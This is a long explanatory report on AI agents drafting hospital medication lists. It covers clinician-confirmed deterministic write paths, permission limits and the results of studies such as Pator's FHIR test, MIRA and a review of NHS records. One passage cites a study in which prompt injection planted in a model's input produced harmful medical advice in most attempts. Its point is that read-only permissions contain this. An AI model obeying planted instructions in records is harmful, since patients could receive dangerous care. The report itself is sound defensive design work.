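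The rule against duplicate anticoagulants would need the hospital's own list of anticoagulants. The World Health Organization's drug classification puts warfarin and apixaban in different subgroups, B01AA and B01AF, so a rule that compares subgroups would miss the pair. A rule that compares the next level up, B01A, would catch it but would also flag aspirin with clopidogrel, which doctors often combine on purpose.

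Even then, the rule cannot determine which drug she takes, so the clinician has to read the letter or ask her. Closing the old warfarin entry is harder because the entry is in the family doctor's system, which the hospital's program normally cannot change. The program can send the practice a request and keep the task open until the practice confirms that it has acted. ClinGuard tracks referrals in a similar way.

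Recording weekly methotrexate as daily is an easier error to guard against. Code that copies the timing from a structured entry avoids the error, and if the model writes the timing, the code can catch the error by comparing it with the entry. When the directions exist only as free text, the hospital needs a specific rule, such as one that blocks daily methotrexate unless the prescriber has recorded a cancer diagnosis. A limit on single doses would not help, because 15 mg is a normal weekly dose.

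The omission of apixaban is the hardest error to prevent. If the agent had received the clinic's prescription or a pharmacy's supply record as a structured entry, the code would find that no line on the list cited it and would block the list. Here, apixaban appears only in one sentence of a letter. The code can require the model to account for the letter, but the model could mark it as containing no medicines, and the code has no structured entry to check that against.

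A rule that checks for atrial fibrillation without an anticoagulant would also fail, because warfarin is still on the list. A rule that flags warfarin without a recent INR, the blood test that guides its dose, might prompt someone to ask the patient about it. But someone has to think of that rule in advance, and it would not help with most other drugs.

### What the design guarantees

If the code and the permissions work as intended, the program writes only changes that a clinician has confirmed, exactly as the clinician confirmed them. It abandons a confirmed write if the record has changed, and must then alert the clinician, who will otherwise assume that the write succeeded.

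Testers can check each part of this guarantee by changing an entry during review, cutting the connection after a write, or sending the same request twice, then comparing the record with what it should contain. The coding error in the veterans' system shows why they should check the stored values as well as whether the data arrived. Nobody can test a model's reading of every possible clinic letter this way.

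A deterministic write path cannot guarantee that the proposal is right or that the clinician reviews it attentively. If the draft mistakenly omits apixaban and the pharmacist confirms warfarin, the code will still write warfarin once, to the correct patient's record, with a complete log.

### Why a missing permission is stronger than an instruction

If the agent has no permission to write, the server rejects any write request from it, regardless of what the model produces. A developer could instead give the agent full access and tell it never to write without confirmation. That instruction would be one piece of text among many in the model's input, so it would make an unconfirmed write less likely but not impossible.

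Text in the record can also override an agent's instructions. *From Guardrails to Compilers* (Zheng, Chua and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which planting instructions in a model's input, known as prompt injection, produced harmful medical advice in 94.4 percent of attempts. A clinic letter containing planted instructions could still corrupt a read-only agent's proposal, but it could not make the agent change the record.

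The restriction must cover every tool the agent has. An agent with read-only FHIR access could still cause a change if it also controlled a browser in which a pharmacist was logged in, or if it could send orders to the ward as messages.

### Why temperature zero is not the same thing

People sometimes describe a model as deterministic when its temperature is zero. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each next token, which is a word or part of one. The model gives each possible token i a score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

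P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. At zero, the software always picks that token. This removes the random choice but doesn't make the highest-scoring token correct.

Pator ran every test at temperature zero. When given records in their raw format, Mistral-7B still left out hydrochlorothiazide, a common blood pressure drug, for 34 of the 53 patients with an active prescription for it. Running the model again would probably have produced much the same omissions. The results changed when Pator gave the models the same records in a different layout.

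The write path can be deterministic even if the model isn't. Two runs may produce different proposals, but once a clinician has confirmed a set of fields, the code handles them the same way whichever run they came from.

### Who has proposed it, and what they have tested

Several groups have proposed parts of this design. In Ye and colleagues' survey of autonomy levels, the highest level, L3, is for agents that plan and use tools under human supervision. Their example is an agent that assembles earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for a human to sign off. They don't say whether code or the model produces the final version of the order.

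ClinGuard shares three researchers with an earlier system, summarised by Pator, in which a model plans a patient's discharge and a deterministic auditor checks the plan. Task coverage rose from 32 to 86 percent with a loop that let the model revise its work. Coverage measures whether a plan addresses the required tasks, so a plan could score well and still list the wrong medicines.

ClinGuard comes closer to the full design. An agent proposes an action, and fixed rules approve it, return it for revision, veto it or escalate it to a person. Software connectors with only the permissions they need then carry out approved actions. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until an authorised clinician signs them.

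Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard on bench tasks, using placement in a skilled nursing facility as their worked example. They did not test it on medication lists or in live care. They took 200 proposals for simulated patients and 100 based on MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified hospital records, and introduced five faults into each, including an invented policy number, outdated patient information and a half-finished task reported as complete. The checks caught 91.1 percent of the faults in the simulated cases and 87.4 percent in the MIMIC-IV cases.

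Most of the misses in the simulated cases involved missing prerequisites. The original proposals already lacked a required document, and a fault counted as caught only if the expected check fired on the altered proposal and not on the original, so the overall figures may understate how well the checks work. But the team derived the faults from the rules that the checks enforce, which makes them easier to catch than faults from real incidents. The results are evidence that ClinGuard can block bad actions, but they don't show that it can complete a valid transaction, since none in the tests reached approval, partly because forms and insurance records were missing.

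In a workshop paper, Zheng and colleagues propose a broader version, which they say they have not implemented. Their system would turn an agent's request into a plan and check its steps against medical and access rules, much as a compiler checks a program before it runs. In their example, a model suggests cetuximab for a bowel cancer with a KRAS mutation, which contraindicates the drug. The system would replace the recommendation with a logged warning.

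Drug-database companies make a related argument. Wolters Kluwer's *Trusted medication intelligence to support high-stakes clinical decisions* (2026) argues that language models should present expert-written medication rules, not generate their own recommendations. Wolters Kluwer sells such content and profits if hospitals agree. The article cites an unnamed study in which a generic model scored 54 percent on basic interaction checks. Its argument is about where recommendations come from, so it supports the checking step more than the separate write.

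### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly object that pharmacists will sometimes confirm errors. Wu and colleagues themselves list automation bias and alert fatigue among the remaining risks. A confirmed error may also be harder to correct than one in a draft, because it has a pharmacist's name on it.

The code's checks partly address this problem, since they remove some errors before anyone has to notice them. The log helps with the errors that get through. If a hospital discovers that its tool misreads one way of writing "weekly", it can use the log to find every list that cited an entry with that wording, but by then patients may have taken the wrong dose.

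Hospitals could also monitor for careless confirmation. ClinGuard raises an alarm when its checker approves everything for a suspiciously long time, and hospitals could do the same for staff. If a pharmacist accepts 500 lines in a row without an edit, the tool may be excellent or the pharmacist may have stopped reading. Rechecking a sample of those lines with the patients would help show which.

Confirmation may also use up the time the model saves. Reyes (2026), in a thesis on discharge instructions, argues that existing language model methods need such extensive review that they lose their benefit. A draft that saves ten minutes of reading on a ten-item list saves no time overall if each line takes a minute to check properly. The draft also doesn't shorten the interview with the patient.

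The difficulty with a deterministic write path is the attention it requires from clinicians, not the computing time. ClinGuard's controls took less than 1 percent of a transaction that lasted about 25 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model. A better screen can reduce the attention required by placing the source sentence beside each line and putting conflicts first. Reyes takes a similar approach by having the model write in a restricted format that clinicians can verify more easily. Wu and colleagues do not claim that ClinGuard reduces workload. A hospital should time the whole process, including corrections, before assuming that it does.

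Another objection to deterministic write paths is that rules cannot express clinical intent. For example, a doctor may withhold apixaban because a patient needs a chest drain, or prescribe two anticoagulants for a few days during a switch. Sabel and colleagues found purely rule-based systems too rigid for medication counselling, but a model's unaided inference too unreliable.

Zheng and colleagues reply to a version of this complaint by separating hard contraindications, which the software blocks, from softer norms, which a clinician may override with a signed reason. They would encode only the parts of guidelines that are nearly unambiguous, and test the rules on past patients to measure how often the rules wrongly block or permit a treatment. Under this scheme, a doctor should be able to override the rule against two anticoagulants.

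Recorded reasons would also supply the labelled examples of intent that a tool for resolving discrepancies needs. But if the software requires a reason too often, clinicians will type anything to get past it. Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians override about 90 percent of alerts that aren't tailored to the patient. A hospital should therefore use few, specific rules, even though they will miss some errors that broader rules would catch.

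The last objection is that an accurate agent with permission to write might do less harm than a slow process with a human check. A patient admitted at night may take the wrong drugs until a pharmacist arrives in the morning, and some patients may never see one. Let e be the chance of an error on a line, h the average harm of an error, d the share of errors that the clinician catches, and w the harm per line from waiting. The expected harm per line is eh if the agent writes directly and e(1 − d)h + w if a clinician confirms first. Direct writing is therefore better when w > edh, that is, when waiting does more harm than the check prevents. If a model makes five errors per 100 lines and clinicians catch three of them, direct writing is better only if the delay over those 100 lines does more harm than the three errors would have done.

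That could be true on some wards, but the design can shorten the wait and still require confirmation. The agent's draft can appear on the emergency doctor's screen within a minute, marked as unconfirmed, while the record stays unchanged. The doctor can then confirm the urgent lines, such as the anticoagulant, and leave less urgent ones, such as vitamin D, for the pharmacist.

The calculation also assumes errors are isolated, but a faulty software update could put the same wrong frequency on hundreds of lists overnight. ClinGuard allows action without human approval only for low-risk administrative tasks, and medication entries don't belong in that group while e is uncertain. A hospital could estimate e by letting the agent draft lists that nobody acts on and comparing them with full pharmacist histories. Counting clinicians' edits would not be enough, because it leaves out the errors they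 miss.

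## Tests on constructed records: how many medicines models miss or invent

In a test on constructed records, the tester knows which medicines belong on each patient's list and can score a model's draft without an interview or a second pharmacist. The main such evidence on drafted medication lists comes from Pator, who gave five language models the records of 200 simulated patients in four formats, for 4,000 runs in all.

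### Two hundred simulated patients

The simulated patients were 40 to 75 years old and had at least ten years of prescriptions. Each had between one and 16 active medicines, with a median of five. Ordinary code turned each patient's prescriptions into four versions of the same history:

- raw JSON, the nested text of labelled fields in which FHIR data normally travels;
- a table with one row per prescription;
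- plain sentences, with the active medicines first under the heading "Currently active medications";
- a timeline from oldest to newest, with active and finished prescriptions mixed together.

Every model received the same instructions, which were to list only the medicines whose status was "active" and to give only their names, exactly as they appeared in the data. A program then compared the names character by character. If it could not read the output as a list, the model scored zero on every measure for that patient.

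Pator's main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall and is closer to the lower of the two than their ordinary average is. A draft that has no wrong entries but misses half the medicines has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67, while the ordinary average is 0.75. Pator calculated all three scores for each patient and then averaged them, so readers cannot recompute the F1 column below from the precision and recall columns.

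All five models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The number in most of their names is their size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. These are the results for three of the models.

| Model | Format | Precision | Recall | F1 | Perfect lists, of 200 | Lists scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Raw JSON | 0.889 | 0.668 | 0.725 | 87 | 20 |
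| Mistral-7B | Plain sentences | 0.932 | 0.903 | 0.915 | 153 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Raw JSON | 0.963 | 0.905 | 0.918 | 138 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain sentences | 0.951 | 0.945 | 0.947 | 173 | 5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Raw JSON | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 196 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Plain sentences | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 197 | 3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Timeline | 0.875 | 0.874 | 0.874 | 174 | 25 |

Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest model, did worse than these three, with F1 scores between 0.64 and 0.70. BioMistral-7B, a version of Mistral-7B with extra training on medical papers, scored zero in every format. According to FHIR MedRecon's *Overview*, part of Pator's online dashboard of results, 791 of BioMistral-7B's 800 outputs were unreadable. Most were garbled text or a repetition of the instructions, so they can't be used to judge which medicines a medical model tends to miss.

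The errors suggest that exact name matching caused most of the 25 zeros on the timeline, a format where the model did worse than on the others, which it handled almost perfectly. Pator instead suggests that the model has trouble working out what is current from a sequence of dates. Two of the 25 outputs were unreadable, and the other 23 had no name that matched exactly. The timeline prints an RxNorm code after each name, and the model often copied the code as well, so "Lisinopril 10 MG Oral Tablet (RxNorm: 314076)" counts as one wrong entry and one missed medicine. Pator found that such variants made up most of the 73 wrong entries in this condition. The averages imply that, of the other 175 patients, 174 got a perfect list and one got an incomplete list with no wrong entries. Scoring by RxNorm code would probably bring the timeline much closer to the other formats.

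### More omissions than wrong entries

Pator's central finding is that models miss active medicines more often than they add wrong ones. Mean precision was higher than mean recall in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and format, and equal in the other five. In four of those ties, BioMistral scored zero on both measures. The fifth was Llama-3.3-70B with plain sentences, where 197 lists were perfect and three were unreadable.

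Unreadable outputs count as zero for both precision and recall, which narrows the gap between the two in the table. Without the 11 unreadable outputs that Mistral-7B produced from raw JSON, its mean precision is 0.94 and its mean recall 0.71. Phi-3.5-mini produced 33 unreadable outputs out of 200 from raw JSON, and its mean precision on the rest was about 0.87. Pator's estimate that roughly 27 percent of this model's entries were wrong is based on its overall precision of 0.73, which includes the zeros for unreadable outputs.

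Finished prescriptions and unusual spellings also lower precision, so invention was rarer than the precision scores suggest. This strengthens the finding about omissions for these models on this task. Pator also cites a study of clinical notes written by language models, with 12,999 annotated sentences, that put omissions at 3.45 percent and hallucinations at 1.47 percent.

It is less clear whether the finding would hold for another prompt or a newer model. Pator's prompt used a capitalised "NOT" to forbid listing inactive medicines, but had no matching warning against omitting active ones. That could have made the models list fewer medicines, but the size of any effect is unknown because only one prompt was tested.

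Newer models also differ in how they trade missed information against invented information. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tests image-reading models on Indian outpatient prescriptions. Muse Spark 1.2 invented the least but was also the least likely to attempt an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted the most hard-to-read fields but was the second most likely to fill in a field that should have stayed blank. Swapping one model for another could therefore change a hospital's mix of errors, even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

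### Long lists and clustered errors

The smaller models did worst on the patients with the most medicines. Mistral-7B's recall was 0.96 for patients with one active medicine and 0.24 for patients with 11, which means it would have missed about eight of the 11 on average. Llama-3.1-8B's recall fell from nearly perfect to about 0.80 for patients with ten or more, while Llama-3.3-70B's showed almost no decline up to 16. The 0.24 is probably a rough estimate, since few of the simulated patients can have had 11 medicines when the median was five, but the decline itself is hard to dismiss.

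Pator found no such decline as the history got longer. Models did about as well on patients with 25 years of prescriptions as on those with ten years. The difficulty seems to come from writing out a long answer, since the medicines were in the input either way.

Long names were a problem too. With plain sentences, 37 percent of the medicines that Mistral-7B missed had names of more than 50 characters, compared with 22 percent of those it listed correctly. Exact matching may explain part of this, because it counts a slightly miscopied name as missed, and a long name has more characters to get wrong. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the medicine that the smaller models missed most often, hydrochlorothiazide, has a full entry of only 37 characters.

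These results can be used to check the formula 1 − rⁿ, which gives the chance of omitting at least one of n medicines if omissions are independent. The table below uses the median of five medicines for every patient, so the expected number of complete lists is 200 × r⁵.

| Model and format | Mean recall (r) | Complete lists expected | Perfect lists observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, raw JSON | 0.993 | 193 | 196 |
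| Llama-3.1-8B, plain sentences | 0.945 | 151 | 173 |
| Mistral-7B, plain sentences | 0.903 | 120 | 153 |
| Mistral-7B, raw JSON | 0.668 | 27 | 87 |

In each case, the model produced more perfect lists than would be expected if its omissions were independent, so the omissions were clustered in fewer patients. The comparison slightly understates this clustering, because a perfect list must also have no wrong entries.

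The evidence for Llama-3.3-70B on raw JSON is weak, because it produced four faulty lists where the formula predicts seven, and chance could easily explain that difference. To bring the mean recall for 200 patients down to 0.993, the four faulty lists must have lacked about 35 percent of their medicines on average. If each list should have had five medicines, this would suggest more than one omission per list, since a single omission would be only 20 percent. But one omission from a list of three would be 33 percent, so four short lists with one omission each would also fit.

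Mistral-7B is the better case. With plain sentences, 47 of its lists were faulty, compared with 80 expected. The difference remains when the five unreadable outputs are left out. The formula then predicts 133 complete lists among the remaining 195, and 153 were perfect.

Part of the reason is that r falls as the list gets longer, whereas the formula assumes it is constant. Estimates based on average recall therefore overstate how many patients have an incomplete list and understate how much is missing from the lists of patients who take many medicines. The 78-year-old woman with ten medicines would be in the group for which Llama-3.1-8B's recall was about 0.80, well below its average in any format. Anyone choosing a model for hospital patients should ask for recall by length of list and for the share of lists that are complete.

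### How much the format helped

Rewriting the same data from raw JSON into plain sentences raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.72 to 0.91. Switching to the newer Llama-3.1-8B and keeping the raw JSON gave about the same improvement.

Pator advises using plain sentences for models of up to eight billion parameters and raw JSON for those of 70 billion or more. The evidence for this advice is uneven. Llama-3.1-8B gained only three points from plain sentences, and Phi-3.5-mini's six-point gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The difference between the two formats was also not significant for Llama-3.3-70B, so raw JSON is not clearly better for large models.

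Mistral-7B may have done poorly on raw JSON partly because some of the records were too long. For 13 patients, the JSON was longer than the 32,000 tokens the model was designed to handle, even though Pator cut each history to at most 100 prescriptions. If all 13 had scored zero on raw JSON and 1 on plain sentences, that would account for 6.5 of the 19 points.

The plain sentences also had the advantage that code had already sorted the active medicines to the top and labelled them. Mistral-7B scored 0.875 on the table and 0.859 on the timeline, neither of which groups the active medicines. Most of the improvement over raw JSON therefore seems to have come from a flatter, shorter layout, and the sorting added perhaps another five points. A developer can make these changes with a few lines of ordinary code and no further training of the model.

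### A query would have solved it

Because Pator's reference list is simply every medicine marked "active", ordinary software can retrieve exactly those entries with one FHIR search:

`MedicationRequest?patient=123&status=active`

After removing duplicate names, the program would score 1.000 for all 200 patients. The best language model scored 0.996 and used far more computing. So the test measures whether a model can follow a simple filter and copy out the result without dropping anything. A model that fails at this will also fail at harder tasks, but a good score is little evidence that a model can do reconciliation, where the status field may be wrong.

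FHIR MedRecon lists 14 active medicines for one patient on the dashboard, a simulated man born in 1958. They include two statins (atorvastatin and simvastatin), two strengths of metoprolol along with a second beta-blocker, and both prasugrel and clopidogrel, clot-preventing drugs that doctors do not normally combine. If he were real, a pharmacist would suspect that several entries were out of date and would call to check. Llama-3.1-8B copied all 14 and scored a perfect 1.000. A draft that sensibly left out simvastatin and clopidogrel would have had a recall of 12/14, or 86 percent.

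The other patient in FHIR MedRecon has nine active medicines, again including two statins, and lisinopril is listed as both 10 mg and 20 mg tablets. The two lisinopril entries could make up a single 30 mg dose, or one could be an old prescription that the other replaced. Reconciliation would mean deciding which, but here too the model got full marks for copying both.

FHIR MedRecon's *About this Research* presents the simulated data as an advantage because the right answer "is known exactly". This is true of the status field, but the data don't specify which medicines the patients actually take. They also include no letters, pharmacy records or patient accounts that could contradict the prescriptions.

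Pator notes that real records contain missing fields, transcription errors and local codes, and predicts that models will do worse on them. It also predicts that looser name matching would raise the scores. The sizes of these opposing effects are unknown, so neither 0.72 nor 0.996 can serve as an estimate of how models would score on hospital records.

A reconciliation tool should therefore copy the structured entries with code and use the model for what a query can't do, such as finding apixaban in a clinic letter. Pator's test contains no letters, so it doesn't measure how well models do this.

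### AMREC and the accuracy of elements

*A conversational artificial intelligence agent for medication reconciliation and review* (Deo et al., 2025) describes AMREC, which draws on a source that simulated prescriptions lack by talking to patients about their medicines. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with additional training first standardizes the existing list by extracting 18 elements from each prescription. A voice agent then goes through the list with the patient, corrects whatever doesn't match, and asks about any other medicines. That last step could have uncovered the ibuprofen that the woman with pneumonia bought without a prescription.

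The extraction model was 98.3 percent accurate across the 18 elements of each prescription. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all 18 right would be 0.983¹⁸, or about 73 percent, and the chance of getting a list of ten medicines entirely right would be about 5 percent.

As with omissions, the errors may well cluster, but element accuracy alone doesn't show whether they do. As many as 98 percent of prescriptions could be entirely correct if the errors all fell on a few badly written ones, compared with about 69 percent if no prescription had more than one error.

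It also gives every element the same weight. The 78-year-old woman's ten medicines have 180 elements in total. A list that recorded her methotrexate as daily and got everything else right would be 99.4 percent accurate, even though taking methotrexate daily could kill her. And because the extraction starts from prescriptions already on the list, its accuracy doesn't reflect medicines missing from the list.

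User testing showed that the voice agent could confirm, correct, remove and add medicines. A hospital would also need to know how often the agent mishears a drug name or removes a medicine because the patient misunderstood the question, and a demonstration of the functions does not show how often these errors occur.

### Conflicting sources and newer models

Pugh and colleagues tested how well a model detects disagreement between sources. They took real text messages between 26 patients and their health coaches and added invented conversations in which a patient contradicts a simulated FHIR record, for example by reporting that they have stopped a medicine the record still lists as active, for a total of 675 sessions. When they tested the comparison step by itself, GPT-4o detected 84.4 percent of the planted discrepancies and 86.7 percent of those labelled as critical to safety.

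The model therefore missed about one in seven of the most dangerous conflicts, even before any losses in the extraction step. This result is more relevant to reconciliation than a near-perfect score on Pator's test, though it covers conditions and symptoms as well as medicines. The conflicts may also be tidier than real ones because another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the scenarios. The safety labels came from the same process, and no clinician judged them. The system flagged conflicts for somebody else to resolve, so its score doesn't measure whether it can choose the right medicine.

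These three projects all tested models from 2023 or 2024. The models' age matters mainly for the results on conflicts, where GPT-4o scored well short of the maximum. On Pator's task, Llama-3.3-70B had already come close to the maximum, and a current model would presumably do the same.

*PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on the records of 225 simulated patients. The model had read-only tools and had to judge whether the record supported a claim, refuted it, contained conflicting evidence or contained too little evidence to decide. One question was whether a patient received a vaccine at their most recent completed visit. To succeed, the model had to give the right label, cite exactly the right entries and, where necessary, complete a full search. It did so in 40.7 percent of runs.

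Some searches failed because the model looked for "completed" visits, which FHIR marks as "finished". When the researchers added a note explaining this, success rose to 51.3 percent. But on cases where the correct answer was "insufficient evidence", agreement fell from 49.2 to 29.3 percent. Failed searches had led the model to that answer by accident, and once it could find the visit, it more often misjudged the evidence. A reconciliation agent that searched for anticoagulants with the wrong status could likewise find none and wrongly report that the patient takes none.

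The questions behind these percentages concern diagnoses, vaccines and test results, and a correct answer with one unnecessary citation counts as a failure, so the percentages are not error rates for medication lists. They do suggest that a strong recent model can still misread FHIR's status fields, even though Pator's instructions explained them in full.

*RxEval* (2026) asks models to recommend treatment. Its examples of errors by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro include cases in which the model ignored an allergy or a current medicine that the record stated explicitly. These are selected failures, so they show that the error still occurs but not how often.

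As of October 2026, no published test appears to have current frontier models reconcile constructed medication records whose sources conflict. The closest published questions are in *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark based on discharge summaries. They cover which medicines are new, which the patient was already taking, and which were stopped and why.

A test on constructed records could go further with modest effort. Its makers could start from simulated prescriptions, decide what each patient really takes, and then write letters, pharmacy records and patient statements that disagree with the prescriptions. For the woman with warfarin and apixaban, the reference answer would include closing the warfarin entry, and a draft that copied every active prescription would fail.

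## Tests on the records of real patients

In tests on real patients' records, nobody knows for certain what the correct medication list is. The tester has to choose a substitute, either what the hospital recorded at the time or what a clinician later concludes from the record.

Two recent studies made opposite choices, and their results look very different. An agent called MIRA matched hospital lists of home medicines almost completely. A model that reviewed English patients' prescriptions got everything right for fewer than half of the patients.

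### MIRA takes a medication history

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an agent built to work through an emergency visit from the first question to admission. MIRA runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and uses OpenAI's o1-preview for planning. Its 574 test cases come from MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records that also supplied some of ClinGuard's tests. Each patient came to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019 with one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a urinary infection.

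MIRA starts with only the patient's main symptom. It then chats with a simulated patient, another language model working from the history that doctors wrote for the real patient. To get a blood result or a scan, MIRA calls a tool that returns the real patient's result.

The agent also records medicines through a tool, filling in the drug, dose, unit, route, frequency and period. Software turns these into a FHIR MedicationRequest and stores it on a test server without human approval. The software limits some fields to valid options, but the agent can still choose the wrong route from the valid ones.

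Ferber and colleagues compared the names of the drugs MIRA listed as taken before admission with the hospital's record, and found a recall of 95.2 percent and a precision of 99.6 percent. At those rates, MIRA would miss 48 of every 1,000 medicines on the hospital's lists and add about four that were not there. Pator also found more omissions than wrong entries on simulated patients.

A physician separately checked 468 complete prescriptions for 56 patients. These mixed home medicines with new orders for the hospital stay, so the check doesn't measure how accurately MIRA recorded the doses of home medicines alone.

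| Field | Correct, of 468 | Share | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written dosing instructions | 467 | 99.8% | 1 |
| Period unit | 467 | 99.8% | 1 |
| Period | 466 | 99.6% | 2 |
| Frequency | 464 | 99.1% | 4 |
| Dose unit | 460 | 98.3% | 8 |
| Dose | 457 | 97.6% | 11 |
| Route | 453 | 96.8% | 15 |

A nurse needs every field of a prescription to be right, and although each field was nearly always correct, the 468 prescriptions contained 42 errors. Between 3.2 and 9.0 percent of prescriptions therefore had at least one mistake, depending on how much the errors overlapped. The period unit, which in FHIR distinguishes weekly methotrexate from daily, was wrong only once, but this is little reassurance because probably very few of the prescriptions were for weekly drugs.

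The physician also looked for six kinds of dangerous prescribing in one set of outputs for each of 56 patients. There were no severe interactions, unsafe opioid orders, drugs that the patient was allergic to, doses unsuited to the patient's kidneys, or risky prescriptions of drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm.

The physician judged all three duplicate treatments clinically reasonable, although the instructions could have been more explicit. One was a repeat order for ondansetron, an anti-sickness drug. Another was insulin and glucose for high potassium. The third was warfarin with enoxaparin, an injected anticoagulant that doctors often continue until warfarin takes effect. A rule that blocks prescribing any two anticoagulants together would have stopped that order until a doctor overrode it.

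Even with no severe interactions found in 56 patients, the true rate could still be about 5 percent. The physician could also rate a case "likely safe" just because nothing in the record suggested otherwise.

### What MIRA's scores leave out

The home-medicine scores compare only names, so they would miss a halved apixaban dose or daily methotrexate.

The hospital's list may also be wrong. Ferber and colleagues took the admission medicines mainly from discharge summaries, using pattern-matching software, and used the medication table from the emergency visit when that failed. MIRA would lose precision for recording a drug that the simulated patient mentioned but the hospital had overlooked. It would gain recall for repeating the hospital's mistake if the list included a drug that the patient no longer took.

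Using a different source could produce a different reference list. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (2026) points out that outpatient notes often record medication starts, stops and holds that may be missing from the structured medication history for the same visit.

A bigger uncertainty is how the simulated patients knew their medicines. Their script was the history of present illness, the doctor's account of the current complaint, and they were supposed to answer "I don't know" to anything outside it. Such histories rarely name every regular medicine, so a recall of 95 percent suggests that the simulated patients were given something close to the hospital's list. If so, the test measured whether MIRA asked about medicines and copied down the answer, which is much easier than finding out what a confused patient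 takes.

The simulated patients were also unusually consistent. When the team rephrased questions, the answers agreed with the originals in 99.4 percent of 622 pairs. By contrast, *Using novel Canadian resources to improve medication reconciliation at discharge* cites a survey in which hospital staff estimated that 87 percent of admitted patients did not know which medicines they took. The estimate reflects staff impressions rather than measurement, but even if the true figure were half as high, interviewing real patients would still be much harder than MIRA's interviews.

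Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that real emergency patients leave things out and contradict themselves more than the patients in their tests. They tested MIRA on some difficult patients, including some who were anxious, some who were convinced they were healthy, and some who spoke only German or French. But those tests measured whether MIRA reached the right diagnosis, and none of the patients had instructions to forget or confuse their medicines.

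The scoring also used a language model. Drug names in the hospital's notes and MIRA's entries can differ, so the model put them into a standard form before ordinary code compared them. The physician checked 466 standardised home medicines against the original notes and found 454 correct in every detail. In many of the 12 errors, the model had added a detail that wasn't in the notes, such as a plausible route. A reconciliation tool must avoid inventing such details, though they probably had little effect on scores that count only drug names.

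The cases may have been easier than average because the team excluded patients whose records lacked a history, an examination or blood results. The remaining records were better documented than a typical hospital's. GPT-4o may also have seen MIMIC-IV in training. Ferber and colleagues think this is unlikely, because researchers must register to use the data, but they can't rule it out and suggest treating the results as a possible upper bound.

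No clinician confirmed anything before MIRA wrote it, so the study is a poor test of a deterministic write path. It is useful for estimating e, the chance that a line contains an error, which is used in the argument about direct writing. Based on the 468 prescriptions, e is between about three and nine errors per 100 lines, at least for these well-documented cases. The study provides no estimate of d, the share of errors that a clinician would catch. Ferber's team does not propose removing the clinician and expects hospitals to begin with narrow tasks, such as reconciling home medicines, under explicit physician review.

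### Reviewing medicines is a different task

Reconciliation establishes which medicines a patient takes, while medication review assesses whether the patient should be taking them. Tabja Bortesi and colleagues treat review as a separate process that evaluates and optimises a patient's medicines.

If the 78-year-old woman with ten medicines has a list that correctly says she takes 15 mg of methotrexate once a week, the reconciliation of that line is complete. This is true even if her kidneys have become too weak for the drug, because noticing that problem is the reviewer's job.

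A model's score on medication review therefore does not measure the error rate of the lists it drafts. The score is still useful evidence about reconciliation, because a reviewer with only the record must first work out which prescriptions the patient is actually taking.

### Medication reviews in Cheshire and Merseyside

Normand and colleagues had access to the records of 2,125,549 adults in one region of the English NHS. The records contained coded diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital episodes, but no free-text clinical notes. The team ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, inside a secure research environment. The model received one patient's history at a time, in date order, and had to list the medication safety issues, cite evidence for each, and propose an intervention. It had one attempt and could not look anything up or ask for more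 information.

The researchers chose 300 patients from a test set of 200,000. Of these, 100 had triggered at least one of ten prescribing safety indicators, which are fixed rules for finding known hazards such as methotrexate prescribed without folic acid. The researchers matched them with 100 patients of similar age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent activity who had triggered none. The last 100 had also triggered none, and the model had flagged half of them. Removing 23 patients with poor data left 277.

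The researchers had hoped to take the right answers from codes in the records that showed whether a past medication review had found a problem, but the codes made almost no difference to how often medicines changed. Within three months, 30.8 percent of medicines changed after reviews coded as finding a problem, compared with 30.2 percent after reviews coded as finding none. The researchers therefore asked a clinician with experience in medication safety to grade every case. The clinician marked each issue the model flagged as right or wrong, noted any it had missed, and judged the proposed intervention.

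The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 patients and none in the other 71. The model flagged all 206, a sensitivity of 100 percent (95 percent confidence interval 98.2 to 100). It did not flag 59 of the other 71, a specificity of 83.1 percent (72.7 to 90.1).

The clinician's check of what the model had flagged showed much worse results. Of the 206 patients who had a problem, the model identified every issue correctly in 121, and its intervention was fully correct in 71 of those, or 34 percent of the 206. It also rightly left 59 patients alone, so it got everything right for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9 percent.

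Even these figures may overstate the model's performance, because the clinician saw its answer before judging each case. People tend to settle near an answer they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. The perfect sensitivity is particularly suspect. When the team ran the model ten times on each patient, it cleared the patients it had originally cleared only 62.9 percent of the time. Yet the clinician, who had seen the original answers, found no problem in any of these patients. Normand and colleagues calculate that the model's inconsistency should have limited agreement on whether a patient had a problem to about 87.8 percent. Observed agreement was 95.7 percent, and they attribute at least the difference to anchoring.

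Relying on one grader can also make the model look worse than it is. In one case, the model recommended a statin for a woman because she had ischaemic heart disease. The clinician marked this as an error because her ten-year risk score was 7.8 percent, below the 10 percent threshold for treatment. But NICE, which publishes the English guidelines, applies that threshold to people who don't yet have cardiovascular disease, so the model may have been right.

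### How the reviews failed

The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause. Only 25, or 14 percent, were factual errors.

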